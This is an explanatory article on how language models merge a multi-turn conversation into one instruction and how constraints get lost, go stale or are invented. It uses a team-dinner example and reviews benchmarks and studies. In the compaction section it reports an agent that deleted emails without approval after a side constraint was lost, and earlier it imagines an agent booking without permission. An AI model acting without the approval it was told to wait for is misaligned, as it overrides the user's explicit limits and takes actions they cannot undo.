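# Merging a multi-turn conversation into one instruction: how language models reconstruct what a user wants, and how constraints are lost or invented

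## What it means to reconstruct a request from a conversation

People seldom give a language model a complete request in one message. They start with something vague, add details as they think of them, change some and take others back. By the end, the request is spread over several messages, with the model's replies in between. Reconstructing the request means turning that dialogue into one instruction that another model can follow without seeing the dialogue. The resulting text is the merged instruction, and the model or prompt that writes it is the rewriter.

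Several papers describe turning a dialogue into a statement of what the user wants, though their designs and terms differ. *RECAP* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that plan on a user's behalf, calls the task intent rewriting. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to a "mediator" between the user and the assistant. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls the resulting statement a "task specification".

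### What the next model can see

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can use only the tokens in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. A chat assistant seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier messages to the model again each time the user writes, but a new conversation starts without them.

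A short dialogue easily fits in a large context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2,500 pages at its rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. Short dialogues are therefore usually merged for other reasons. Often the instruction has to be passed to a separate model with its own window. Another reason is that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot" and reports it in all models to some degree. A dialogue also contains the assistant's earlier guesses, which stay in the window after the user has corrected them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* treats their influence on later answers as a form of pollution.

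Liu and colleagues express the split between understanding a request and carrying it out as a formula. Write C for the dialogue so far, I for what the user actually wants, and R for the response. Then, summing over the things the user might want:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers intent I from conversation C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives response R once it has inferred that intent. A model that is excellent at carrying out tasks can still fail if it infers the wrong intent. The merged instruction is a written estimate of I, so the rewriter infers the intent and another model carries it out.

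The dialogue is often still needed after the intent is clear, contrary to what the formula assumes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* gives the example "sharpen sentence 2", which refers to a draft that exists only in the assistant's messages. The paper calls such turns referential, and calls a turn self-contained if the user's own messages are enough. A merged instruction for a referential turn has to include the text the user refers to, so that the next model can work on it.

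### A team dinner in March

Suppose a user writes, "Help me plan a team dinner in March." The assistant suggests Italian food. The user neither agrees nor objects, and adds, "About 12 people, under 50 dollars each." The assistant offers to look for a private room. The user doesn't respond to this either, and writes, "Two are vegan. Don't book anything until I've seen the list." The assistant then lists three Italian places, the second 40 minutes away, and the user replies, "Actually make it 15. The second one is too far."

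Suppose that a rewriter turns this into:

> Book an Italian restaurant with a private room for 15 in March, under 50 dollars a head, with vegan options.

Much of this is right. It has the corrected headcount, the month, the price limit and some provision for the vegans. Someone skimming it would probably accept it.

The merged instruction has nonetheless lost a constraint. A constraint is a condition the user has set on the result or on how the work is done, and it is lost when it still applies in the dialogue but is missing from the merged instruction. Here, the missing constraint is that the assistant must not book before the user has seen the list. It still applies even though the user has now seen a list, because that list was for 12 people, the user has just rejected part of it, and the user has never told the assistant to go ahead. Given the merged instruction, an agent with access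 to a reservation system would book a table.

The ban on booking is what *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a side constraint, which governs how a system carries out its task. A side constraint stays in force until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. Removing one changes the range of acceptable behaviour but leaves the goal of the task intact. The faulty instruction therefore still describes a sensible dinner, which helps explain why the missing ban is hard to notice.

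The private room is an invented constraint, a condition in the merged instruction that the user neither stated nor accepted. The assistant offered it, and the user replied about something else. According to Liu and colleagues, models frequently mistake this kind of fragmentary follow-up for confirmation of what they had assumed. The mistake could exclude a restaurant that has no private room but would suit the team well. "Italian" is harder to classify, because the user never asked for it but rejected one Italian restaurant only for its distance and did not reject the other two.

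A merged instruction can also go wrong by keeping a stale constraint, which is one the user has replaced or withdrawn. The faulty merge would have contained one if it had asked for a table for 12. The user did say 12, so a search of the dialogue would find it, and only the later message shows that it no longer applies.

These definitions can be stated by comparing two sets. Let D be the constraints in force at the end of the dialogue and M the constraints in the merged instruction. A constraint in D but not in M is lost. A constraint in M but not in D is stale if the user once set it, and invented if the user never set or accepted it. In practice, a constraint can also be partly kept. For example, "with vegan options" keeps only some of the information that two of the guests are vegan.

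### A merged instruction is not a summary

The obvious way to merge a conversation into one instruction is to ask a model to summarise it. Mitra and colleagues tried this, along with a more detailed prompt that asked for a single instruction-style sentence reflecting the user's final goal and leaving out noise. In one of their examples, the user wants to bake a birthday cake, the assistant asks what kind, and the user decides to make chocolate chip cookies instead. Their example of a bad rewrite describes a plan for a birthday celebration that "initially involves baking a cake, but ultimately consists of making" cookies, while the good one is "Prepare a batch of fresh chocolate chip cookies."

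The bad rewrite is a fairly accurate account of the conversation, but it is a poor instruction because the recipient has to work out whether the user still wants a cake. A summary reports what was said, whereas a merged instruction states what the user now wants, so the same content can be correct in one and wrong in the other. A summary of the dinner conversation could truthfully say "The assistant offered to look for a private room", but adding "with a private room" to the instruction would be an error. A summary could also leave out a short remark about not booking yet and still be fair, since the conversation was mostly about restaurants, but the instruction has to include it.

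The wording of the prompt does not determine whether a model produces a summary or a reconstructed request, since the detailed prompt used by Mitra and colleagues also begins with the word "Summarize". The distinction depends on the standard the output has to meet. Some experimental evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, a model that faithfully summarised the history did not reproduce the gain from rebuilding the specification from the user's messages, even with more computation.

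### Underspecified and fully specified requests

A request is fully specified if it contains everything needed to do the task correctly, and underspecified otherwise. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) illustrates this with a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Given all at once, the problem has one answer, five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and he gains 12. In the piecemeal version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and finally the melting in later messages.

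Just before that last message, the problem looks complete. Sixty snowballs at 20 an hour takes three hours, and nothing in the conversation suggests that this answer is wrong. An underspecified request can therefore look complete, and a model may have no sign that it is answering too early.

Researchers can avoid this problem when they write the task themselves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a benchmark paper on underspecification, counts a conversation as underspecified until the user has revealed a predefined set of constraints sufficient for the task. The set was still difficult to draw up. Eight people audited the 504 generated conversations and found a systematic defect: some supposedly necessary constraints only confirmed what anyone would have assumed by default. After repairs and deletions, 423 conversations remained.

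Nobody has drawn up such a set for the team dinner. At the end of that conversation, the request still lacks a date and a city, among other things, and merging the messages cannot supply them. A merged instruction can therefore be faithful to the dialogue and still underspecified. Sources disagree about how the rewriter should handle these gaps. Under the sample rewriting prompt in OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, the rewriter must not invent details the user has not provided and should mark any essential but missing dimension as open-ended. The prompt from Mitra and colleagues is looser and permits assumptions "only if necessary". Liu and colleagues want the rewriter to recover what the user left out. They argue that the dialogue alone does not contain this information, so the rewriter should also use evidence of how that user has expressed things in the past.

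The strict line is the safer default when the rewriter knows nothing about the user beyond the conversation. Someone can still notice an open gap and ask about it, but once the rewriter fills it with a guess, the next model can't tell the guess from the user's own words.

If the merged instruction leaves a gap, the next model may fill it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) took 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left different ones out of the prompt, and checked whether the output still met them. The models often guessed the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to get worse when a developer updated the model. So a constraint the user stated is worth including even if a capable model would probably have assumed it. But putting every requirement into a single prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions.

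### Where the merging happens

Reconstruction can happen just before an agent plans. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Mitra and colleagues study a system in which one model talks to the user and a separate planner breaks the request into steps. When the planner gets the raw dialogue, it can include steps the user doesn't want. In one example, a user asks for an Italian restaurant, the assistant asks whether that means pasta or pizza, and the user switches to Mexican food. The resulting plan still includes searches for pizza and pasta. In another, the user wants to book a flight but only wants information about hotels, and the plan books both. Leaving the dialogue unmerged therefore doesn't prevent such errors, because the planner then has to do the same interpretation itself.

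OpenAI builds this step into Deep Research in ChatGPT. The product first asks the user clarifying questions, then has an intermediate model rewrite the request and the answers into one detailed prompt before starting the research model. Developers who call the research model directly have to arrange the clarifying questions and the rewriting themselves. OpenAI warns them that the model will not ask for missing information and that a run can take tens of minutes. A lost constraint may go unnoticed until the report arrives.

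People also merge requests when they restart a conversation that has gone wrong. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and pasting the reply into a new conversation. A user who reads the reply can correct it before pasting it.

Compaction offers no such moment by default. When a long conversation or agent task approaches the limit of the context window, the system replaces the older turns with a model-written summary, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. The summary has to cover the user's request along with everything else the agent needs to carry on, such as design decisions and unresolved bugs in a programming task. Anthropic cautions that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". The ban on booking in the dinner conversation could be lost this way. Wang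 and colleagues observed a similar case, in which an agent had been ordered not to act until told. It deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before.

Finally, an evaluator needs a merged instruction to grade against. Benchmarks built from complete instructions already include one, but for a real conversation it has to be derived. The method in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* derives a specification from the user's messages alone, so that the assistant's messages cannot influence it. A second step compares the assistant's work with the specification and lists what the assistant got right and where it diverged. In the dinner conversation, the first step would have to interpret "The second one is too far", which means little without the assistant's list, though the second step has access to the full history.

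Mistakes in a reference are especially a problem because they change what the grade measures. If an evaluator used the faulty dinner instruction, an assistant that drew up a new list for 15 people and waited for the user's approval would fail for not having booked, while one that reserved a private room without approval would pass.

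## How a request is spread across turns, and what each turn changes

The user's last message in the dinner conversation is "Actually make it 15. The second one is too far." An agent that received only this message would not know the month or the price limit, or even that the user wants a dinner. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured how often this happens in real conversations.

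The main sample is 670 English multi-turn conversations from a proprietary commercial collection. Tannenbaum analysed 302 of them first, then repeated the analysis on the other 368. A second sample has 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of people from several countries talking to language models. The study covers only the users' messages.

### What the final message contains

Tannenbaum calculated what share of the distinct words in each user's messages appeared in the final message, leaving out common words such as "the". The median share was 35.6% in the commercial conversations and 36.4% in PRISM.

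These shares are low mostly because a final message is short compared with the whole conversation, so it can't contain many of the conversation's words. Drawing the same number of words at random from everything the user wrote would give an expected median of 34.4% in the commercial sample, close to what Tannenbaum observed.

Word overlap is also a poor guide to meaning. In the dinner conversation, "12" and "15" count as two words, but the second number replaces the first, so a correct merged instruction would contain only the second. A final question such as "Which one would you pick?" may depend on all the earlier conditions without repeating any of their words.

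The other measurement relates more directly to constraints. Tannenbaum searched each message for explicit cues in nine categories: price, location, the intended user or use, required attributes, time, alternatives, corrections, comparisons, and requests for explanation or evidence. Tannenbaum then compared the categories in the final message with those in the earlier ones.

| Share of conversations in which... | Commercial | PRISM |
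|---|---|---|
| the final message has at most half of the user's distinct words | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| no single message has more than half of those words | 30.1% | 48.7% |
| a category appears earlier but not in the final message | 50.3% | 44.8% |
| a category appears for the first time in the final message | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| the final message has every category in the conversation* | 26.1% | 26.2% |
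| no single message has every category* | 32.2% | 24.9% |

*Only conversations with at least one category: 456 commercial and 4,534 from PRISM.

In about half of the commercial conversations, the final message leaves out a category that the user had mentioned before. The figure hardly changes (50.5%) when final messages that only close the conversation or have almost no content are excluded. Tannenbaum illustrates the problem with an invented user who asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds "Under $900, with good Linux support", and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message contains a correction and a comparison, but the budget appears only in an earlier message.

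Choosing the fullest message instead of the last one would work better, though not reliably. In about two thirds of the commercial conversations where the search found any category, one message contained every category found in that conversation. But a message that gives a budget counts as covering price even if the user later changes the budget, so the fullest message may contain the old one. The search found no category in 214 of the 670 conversations, so the study doesn't show where the request is in those.

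The problem is more common in longer conversations. At least one category appeared only before the final message in 36.5% of commercial conversations with two user messages, compared with 72.2% of those with five or more. Longer conversations may also differ in other ways, such as task difficulty, so Tannenbaum followed the same 187 commercial conversations, all with at least five user messages, from one message to the next. A median of 24.5% of the user's vocabulary had appeared after the first message, 57.1% after the third and 86.8% after the fifth.

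The category figures come from a search for explicit wording, which misses some requirements and misreads some negations. The search also never removes a category once it has appeared. If a user sets a price limit and later drops it, price still counts as missing from a final message that doesn't mention it. The 50.3% is therefore the share of conversations in which the final message omits something the user once mentioned, whether or not the user still wants it. The commercial conversations are not a random sample of how people use assistants. Tannenbaum did not rerun any prompts, so the study doesn't measure how much the omissions would change a model's answer.

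Many later messages don't depend on the earlier conversation. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used a language model to classify user messages in real multi-turn chats and found that 36.4% were self-contained. Of the 50 conversations they read themselves, some were a series of corrections to one piece of work, and others were loosely related questions that each stood alone. Merging such questions into one instruction would combine tasks the user never meant to combine, so a rewriter has to determine how each message affects the request before merging anything.

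### Reveal, revision and switch

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) models these changes formally. It describes an intent as a function with arguments, as in a computer program. The function is the task, such as finding a restaurant, and the arguments are its details, such as the city and the cuisine. After message t, f_t is the function, A_t is the arguments with the values the user has in mind, and K_t is the arguments the user has revealed so far. The full model also includes the correct answer, which the researchers need for grading.

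In their example, the user has asked for a restaurant in New York. If the user then adds "I am vegan", this is an argument reveal. The task and its details stay as they were, and only the revealed part grows:

f_t = f_{t−1},  A_t = A_{t−1},  K_{t−1} ⊆ K_t

If the user instead changes New York to Brooklyn, this is an argument revision. The number of revealed arguments stays the same, but at least one value a_i is different:

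f_t = f_{t−1},  |K_t| = |K_{t−1}|,  a_{i,t} ≠ a_{i,t−1} for some i

In a function switch, the task changes, so f_t ≠ f_{t−1}. The user might go from finding a restaurant to booking a table there. Details that both tasks share, such as the city, keep their values. On the arithmetic problems that Tack and colleagues used, function switches lowered accuracy more than the other two moves did.

The definition of a reveal assumes the user wanted the detail all along. Real users may discover what they want only when they see the options, and Tannenbaum points out that we can't tell from a transcript whether a user disclosed a preference late or changed it. This doesn't affect merging, because the new detail goes into the instruction either way.

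### A merge rule for each move

Let D_t be the set of constraints in force after message t. The set D from the earlier comparison with the merged instruction is then the last of these sets. A reveal adds a constraint c:

D_t = D_{t−1} ∪ {c}

A revision takes out the old constraint and puts in the new one:

D_t = (D_{t−1} \ {c_old}) ∪ {c_new}

When a turn replaces one part of an earlier request, the rest of the request stays the same. This is an old idea in dialogue systems. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020) includes a "revise" operator that works this way.

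It is harder to tell whether a new constraint adds to an old one or replaces it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) allows at most one active constraint of each type, so a second word limit automatically replaces the first. That works for a headcount, but a user can want two values of the same type. *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (Campagna, Semnani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks for the phone numbers of both Churchill and Magdalene colleges, where replacing the first name with the second would lose half the request.

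A new constraint can replace an old one even when the two are compatible. Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, gives the example of a user who replaces "at most 500 words" with "at most 800 words". A 400-word answer satisfies both limits, but keeping the old limit would defeat the purpose of raising it. The rewriter therefore has to judge what the user meant, not just check whether the constraints are compatible, and words such as "actually" and "instead" are often the best evidence. Benchmark designers don't face this problem because they decide in advance which constraints replace which. *SEQUOR* (2026), for example, has separate test sets for constraints that accumulate and constraints that replace one another.

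When a user replaces one value with another, details that belonged to the old value can also remain. In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for displaying complex data in a few dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a distance measure from its own UMAP code, which introduced a bug. A rewriter should carry over the user's other requirements, but not settings that the assistant chose for something the user later replaced.

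The model by Tack and colleagues has no move for withdrawing a constraint. A reveal never makes the revealed set smaller and a revision keeps it the same size, so neither can represent "Forget the price limit." A function switch could drop the limit, but only by changing the task. The omission suits their experiments, which build each conversation backwards from a complete benchmark task and need the whole task to be in force at the end. Merging real conversations requires a further rule:

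D_t = D_{t−1} \ {c}

Varshney and Yadav include this move and keep what they call a tombstone for each constraint that the user has withdrawn or replaced. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, does the same for withdrawn constraints and explains that "the record survives, the obligation does not". The tombstone is for the rewriter's use, and the merged instruction needs only the constraints still in force. Withdrawing a constraint is different from reversing it. A user who no longer requires a private room may still be happy with one, so the merged instruction should not ask for a restaurant without a private room.

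On a function switch, the rewriter changes the task and keeps every constraint that still applies. If the user moves from finding a restaurant to booking it, the headcount and the month carry over, but a request to list three options does not. Side constraints need particular care because one that has little effect during a search, such as a ban on booking without approval, matters most once the task becomes booking.

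Users may also abandon a task. In an example from Campagna and colleagues, a user asks for a restaurant reservation. When the assistant asks for a day and time, the user replies "Nevermind. Not at this time" and asks for a hotel's postcode. The merged instruction should then drop the reservation. The simulated users of Tack and colleagues can't abandon a task, because they switch tasks only after giving every detail of the current one.

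Whether an earlier constraint carries over can depend on what the assistant said in between. In another example from Campagna and colleagues, a user asks for a cheap restaurant and then writes, "Do you have anything with Indian food?" If the assistant has just reported many cheap restaurants, the user probably wants one that is both cheap and Indian. If it has reported that there are none, the user has probably dropped the price requirement. The user's words are the same in both cases, so a rewriter that saw only the user's messages could not tell which request was meant.

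### What the three moves leave out

In the model by Tack and colleagues, every detail comes from the user. In practice, an assistant also makes proposals, which become constraints only if the user accepts them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws this principle from research on human dialogue, where a contribution becomes shared ground only once there is enough evidence that the other person has understood and accepted it. A rewriter can therefore keep each proposal out of D until the user accepts it.

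Users rarely accept an assistant's proposals explicitly. Chen and colleagues used language models to find 395 proposals in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and to classify the users' replies. They counted only proposals about what the assistant itself would do next. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them, and another 2.0% within stated limits. They accepted 41.3% implicitly, moving the proposed activity forward without explicitly agreeing to it. They revised 21.5% and did not take up 24.3% at all.

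The large group of implicit acceptances is the difficult one. In one constructed example, the assistant proposes registering the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." The user seems content with in-person sessions this time, but has not asked for them every time. A cautious rule is to treat implicit acceptance as permission for the immediate step, not as a standing constraint. Requiring an explicit "yes" would be too strict because it would discard many choices that users are acting on.

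A user may also limit a change to one occasion. Yang treats "just this once" as an exception rather than a withdrawal, because the original constraint returns when the exception ends. Suppose the dinner user had written, "The first place can go over 50 dollars." The merged instruction should keep the price limit, which still applies to the other restaurants, and state the exception. It should drop the exception if the first place is no longer an option.

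Similarly, the safest way to merge a conditional constraint is to copy the condition together with the requirement. Under Yang's scheme, such a constraint is dormant whenever its condition doesn't hold. If the user had written, "If more than 20 people come, we'll need a buffet", the constraint would be dormant at the current headcount of 15. A merged instruction that included the buffet unconditionally would contain an invented constraint, while one that left it out would fail if six more people signed up.

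A refinement can also look like a change of task, and the RECAP benchmark by Mitra and colleagues includes such cases. If the user planning the dinner asked, "Is there a good bakery nearby?", they might be running a separate errand or planning dessert. Treating the question as a new task could lose the headcount and the vegan requirement, whereas treating an unrelated question as part of the dinner would add a false requirement. A change of subject also does not necessarily mean that the user has finished with the old task. Varshney and Yadav include digressions after which the user returns to the original task and expects the earlier constraints to hold.

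Estimates of how often users start a new task differ widely. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 57.0% of user messages extended or built on the previous task and 12.5% were completely new requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that 40.40% of user messages in WildChat were new requests. The figures differ partly because of definitions. The WildChat analysis has no category for extending a task, and it counts a second translation on the same theme as new. Jin and colleagues also recruited people to spend up to ten minutes on each of two tasks of their own choosing, which probably encouraged them to stay on one subject. A rewriter can't safely assume that a message continues the previous task or starts a new one without looking at the conversation.

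### The dinner conversation, turn by turn

The table below applies these rules to the whole dinner conversation. It includes the assistant's messages, although none of them adds a constraint by itself.

| What happens | Move | Constraints in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help planning a team dinner in March. | Sets the task and reveals the month | March |
| The assistant suggests Italian food. | Proposal | No change |
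| The user gives a headcount of about 12 and a limit of 50 dollars each. | Two reveals, no reply to the proposal | March; about 12 people; under 50 dollars each |
| The assistant offers to look for a private room. | Proposal | No change |
| The user mentions two vegans and forbids booking before seeing the list. | Two reveals, no reply to the proposal | March; about 12 people; under 50 dollars each; two vegans; no booking before approval |
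| The assistant lists three Italian places, the second 40 minutes away. | Provides options | No change |
| The user changes the number to 15 and rejects the second place as too far. | One revision and one reveal | March; 15 people; under 50 dollars each; two vegans; no booking before approval; nearer than 40 minutes |

The function stayed the same throughout, since the user asked for help planning a dinner and mentioned booking only to forbid it for now. The faulty merged instruction began with "Book", so it left out the ban and also changed the function from planning to booking.

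The last message, "Actually make it 15", takes the most interpretation because 15 could replace either the 12 people or the 50 dollars. The headcount is much more likely, since 15 dollars would be an odd new limit for a restaurant dinner. The other constraints stay the same. The price limit is per person, so it doesn't depend on the headcount. If the user had set a total of 600 dollars instead, going from 12 to 15 people would have cut the amount per person from 50 dollars to 40, and it would have been worth asking whether the total still applied. The number of vegans stays at two because the user hasn't changed it, although the three extra guests might include another.

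The rewriter can interpret "make it 15" from the user's earlier message, but it needs the assistant's list to interpret "The second one is too far." With only the user's messages, it would know that something was too far away, but not what it was or how far. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of dependence coreferential in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. Huang and colleagues found a similar message in WildChat, from a user who had asked for references: "The second one is not working."

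Even with the list, turning the complaint into a constraint takes a small inference. The user rejected one restaurant, but the reason applies to any other that is at least as far away, so the loosest limit that fits is "nearer than 40 minutes". A restaurant 35 minutes away might also be too far, but nothing in the conversation shows that, so a stricter limit such as 20 minutes would be invented.

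Italian food and the private room never enter the set of constraints. The user didn't take up the offer of a room. In replying to the list of Italian places, the user at most implicitly accepted those restaurants as options, and might be just as happy with a nearby Thai restaurant. The first and third places on the list are still candidates, and a merged instruction could name them for the next model to check against the new headcount, as long as it doesn't require Italian food.

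## Rewriting the whole dialogue in one pass

The simplest rewriters read the finished transcript once and write the merged instruction directly, without updating the request after every message as the table for the dinner conversation does. The model therefore has to resolve every addition, correction and withdrawal in a single reply.

### From search queries to instructions

Researchers first worked on a narrower version of this task in conversational search, where a person asks several questions in a row and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) attributes this dependence to anaphora, where a word such as "it" refers to something earlier, and ellipsis, where the person leaves out words that the context supplies. A search engine built for standalone queries can't handle either, so a rewriter turns the latest question into a query that makes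 sense by itself. *Enhancing Conversational Search* (2023) explains that this avoids retraining the search engine.

CANARD, an early public dataset for the task, contains conversational questions that people rewrote by hand. According to *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020), the first work on CANARD judged only the quality of the rewrites. That paper also tested whether rewriting helped a system find the right passages.

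A search query can leave out some of what the user said because a search returns many results. In *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026), the search engine returns a fixed number of the most relevant passages, and a model uses them to write the answer. If the query omits a condition, the passage the user needs may drop from second place to eighth and still reach that model. Extra words also do little harm. The prompt in *ConvSearch-R1* (2025) asks for a rewrite that is "as informative as possible". The dinner conversation might become the query "restaurants with vegan options for 15 people under 50 dollars". This query omits the ban on booking, which doesn't matter here because a search engine can't book a table.

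*Multi-User MultiWOZ* (Jo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to merging a conversation into one instruction. Its rewriter turns a short chat between two people deciding what to ask a booking assistant into a single request containing "all and only task-relevant information". To build the dataset, paid workers expanded single messages from existing booking dialogues into chats, so the original message could serve as the correct rewrite. The largest of the four models tested, all from 2019, kept 95.4% of the values the users had given, such as a day or a destination, but 16.5% of the names, dates and similar items in its rewrites did not appear in the correct ones.

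That 16.5% includes both invented values and values that one user proposed and the other replaced. In one chat, the first person asks for a train on Thursday, the second says they need to go on Wednesday, and the first agrees. One of the smaller models still put Thursday in its rewrite. A search engine given both days could return trains for both, but a booking system has to pick one.

### Transcript in, instruction out

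To merge a conversation in one pass, the software writes it out as text and labels each message with its speaker. It inserts this text into a fixed prompt that tells the model what the merged instruction should contain. The model then writes the instruction, and the software passes it to the planner or agent without the transcript. If the user sends another message, the software repeats the process on the longer transcript.

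This takes only one extra call to a model, and the developer doesn't have to list in advance the kinds of detail a user might give. But the model produces only the final text. If the ban on booking is missing, nobody can tell whether the model dropped it by mistake or treated it as having expired when the user saw the first list.

### The RECAP benchmark

Mitra and colleagues built RECAP to test how well this method works for a planner. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, both released in 2024, generated conversations between a user and an assistant, and people checked them, edited some and discarded others. The final set has 810 conversations of at most 20 messages each, spread evenly over five topics (cooking, programming, health, flights and restaurants) and three lengths. The work appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

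The conversations are also divided equally among five types:

- **Shifted intent:** the user changes the goal, as in the earlier example where a birthday cake becomes chocolate chip cookies.
- **Noisy input:** irrelevant remarks surround the request. The noise can be mild, such as a greeting and a thank-you.
- **Underspecified intent:** the request lacks detail. One user wants to cook for a party, doesn't know how many people are coming, and asks only for something easy to eat.
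- **Multi-intent:** the user wants several things. Some of these conversations contain separate tasks, but one is about a single meal that has to be healthy, tasty, quick and cheap.
- **Perfect intent:** the request is clear, such as a recipe for chicken parmesan with spaghetti for four.

Mitra and colleagues compared three rewriters. Dummy copies the transcript unchanged. Basic uses GPT-4o, prompted only to summarize the transcript. Advanced uses the more detailed prompt described earlier, which also includes a warning that the user may have changed the goal completely or only added specifications.

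Each rewriter's output went to the same planner, a GPT-4o model that received the conversation only when Dummy had copied it. The planner produced a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are dependencies between steps. Since only the input varied, differences between the plans came from the rewriting.

Three annotators then read the conversation and two of the plans, in random order and without knowing which rewriter each plan came from. Each annotator chose the better plan or declared a tie, and the majority decided. They judged whether a plan reflected the user's latest intent, avoided fabricated or unnecessary steps, was specific, included every necessary step and put the steps in a sensible order.

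Human judgements are expensive, so this comparison used only part of the dataset. The published percentages correspond to 105 conversations, with three pairs of plans for each. The table shows how often each rewriter's plan won or lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Type of conversation | Dummy: wins / losses | Basic: wins / losses | Advanced: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted intent | 21.4% / 19.0% | 2.4% / 50.0% | 50.0% / 4.8% |
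| Noisy input | 23.8% / 21.4% | 11.9% / 33.3% | 31.0% / 11.9% |
| Multi-intent | 14.3% / 38.1% | 19.0% / 28.6% | 40.5% / 7.1% |
| Underspecified intent | 12.5% / 32.5% | 20.0% / 10.0% | 17.5% / 7.5% |
| Perfect intent | 11.4% / 25.0% | 15.9% / 11.4% | 20.5% / 11.4% |
| All | 16.7% / 27.1% | 13.8% / 26.7% | 31.9% / 8.6% |

Advanced won 31.9% of its comparisons and lost 8.6%. Basic, the ordinary summary, won 13.8% and lost 26.7%, no better than Dummy, the raw transcript. So an ordinary summary gave the planner no overall advantage, and Advanced's improvement came from telling the model what to look for.

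The difference was largest when the user had changed the goal. Basic lost half of its 42 comparisons on these conversations and won one. The totals imply that, in 21 direct comparisons with the raw transcript, it lost seven or eight and won at most one. Mitra and colleagues attribute this to summaries omitting important details. Another reason may be that summaries keep what the user has abandoned, as the one in their example did with the birthday cake. A transcript at least shows the order of events and the user's exact words, so the planner has a chance to detect the change.

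More than half of all comparisons were ties, so the choice of rewriter often made no difference to the annotators. It mattered more in longer conversations. In a separate test on 70 simpler dialogues, annotators preferred Advanced's plan to Dummy's in 50% of the short conversations and 63.3% of the long ones.

These results provide little evidence about side constraints. None of the five criteria covers whether a plan respects a condition such as "don't book until I've seen the list", and the requirement to include every necessary step could even favour a plan that includes the booking anyway. An annotator might still penalise such a plan for ignoring the user's intent, but the benchmark doesn't report this separately.

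The assistant in RECAP also has an easier role than the one in the dinner conversation. Mitra and colleagues instructed it to only ask questions, and removed conversations in which it tried to solve the task. It therefore never gives users a list of restaurants to which they could reply, "The second one is too far."

### Refinements that look like new requests

Advanced won most often on every type of request except underspecified ones. Mitra and colleagues explain this with what they call fake intent shifts, in which the user adds detail to a request in words that could also be read as a new request. In their example, a user wants to learn Python and JavaScript. The assistant asks what for, and the user answers, "I want to build mobile and web apps."

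A rewriter that too readily infers a change of goal might reduce this to "Build mobile and web apps." The planner would then list steps for developing an app, although the user had asked for help learning to program. A better rewrite keeps both parts of the request, learning Python and JavaScript and using them to build apps.

Advanced's prompt makes this mistake more likely because it mentions the possibility of a complete change and tells the model to capture the latest intent. Basic's prompt does neither, and a plain summary tends to include both the languages and the apps. That tendency can improve Basic's result here, although it makes the result worse when the user abandons an earlier request, as with the cake.

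The fake shift is a plausible way for a rewriter to fail, but there is little evidence that Advanced did worse than Basic overall on underspecified requests. Basic won eight of its 40 comparisons and lost four, while Advanced won seven and lost three, so each won four more than it lost.

The last message of the dinner conversation, "Actually make it 15", poses the same problem. "Actually" introduces a new goal in the cookie example, but here only the number of guests changes. A rewriter that assumed the word always signals a new goal could drop the price limit and the mention of vegans along with the old headcount.

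### Training a rewriter on preferred plans

Mitra and colleagues also tried to improve the rewriter by training it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of outputs with the better one labelled. For each pair of plans, they labelled the rewrite that led to the preferred plan as the better one, so nobody had to write a correct merged instruction by hand.

Let x be the conversation, y₊ the rewrite that led to the preferred plan and y₋ the other rewrite. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training produces y, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the original model. For each pair, training reduces the loss

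−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model makes the preferred rewrite more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the original model does. The constant β, set to 0.1 here, controls how close the trained model stays to the original, and a smaller value lets it move further away.

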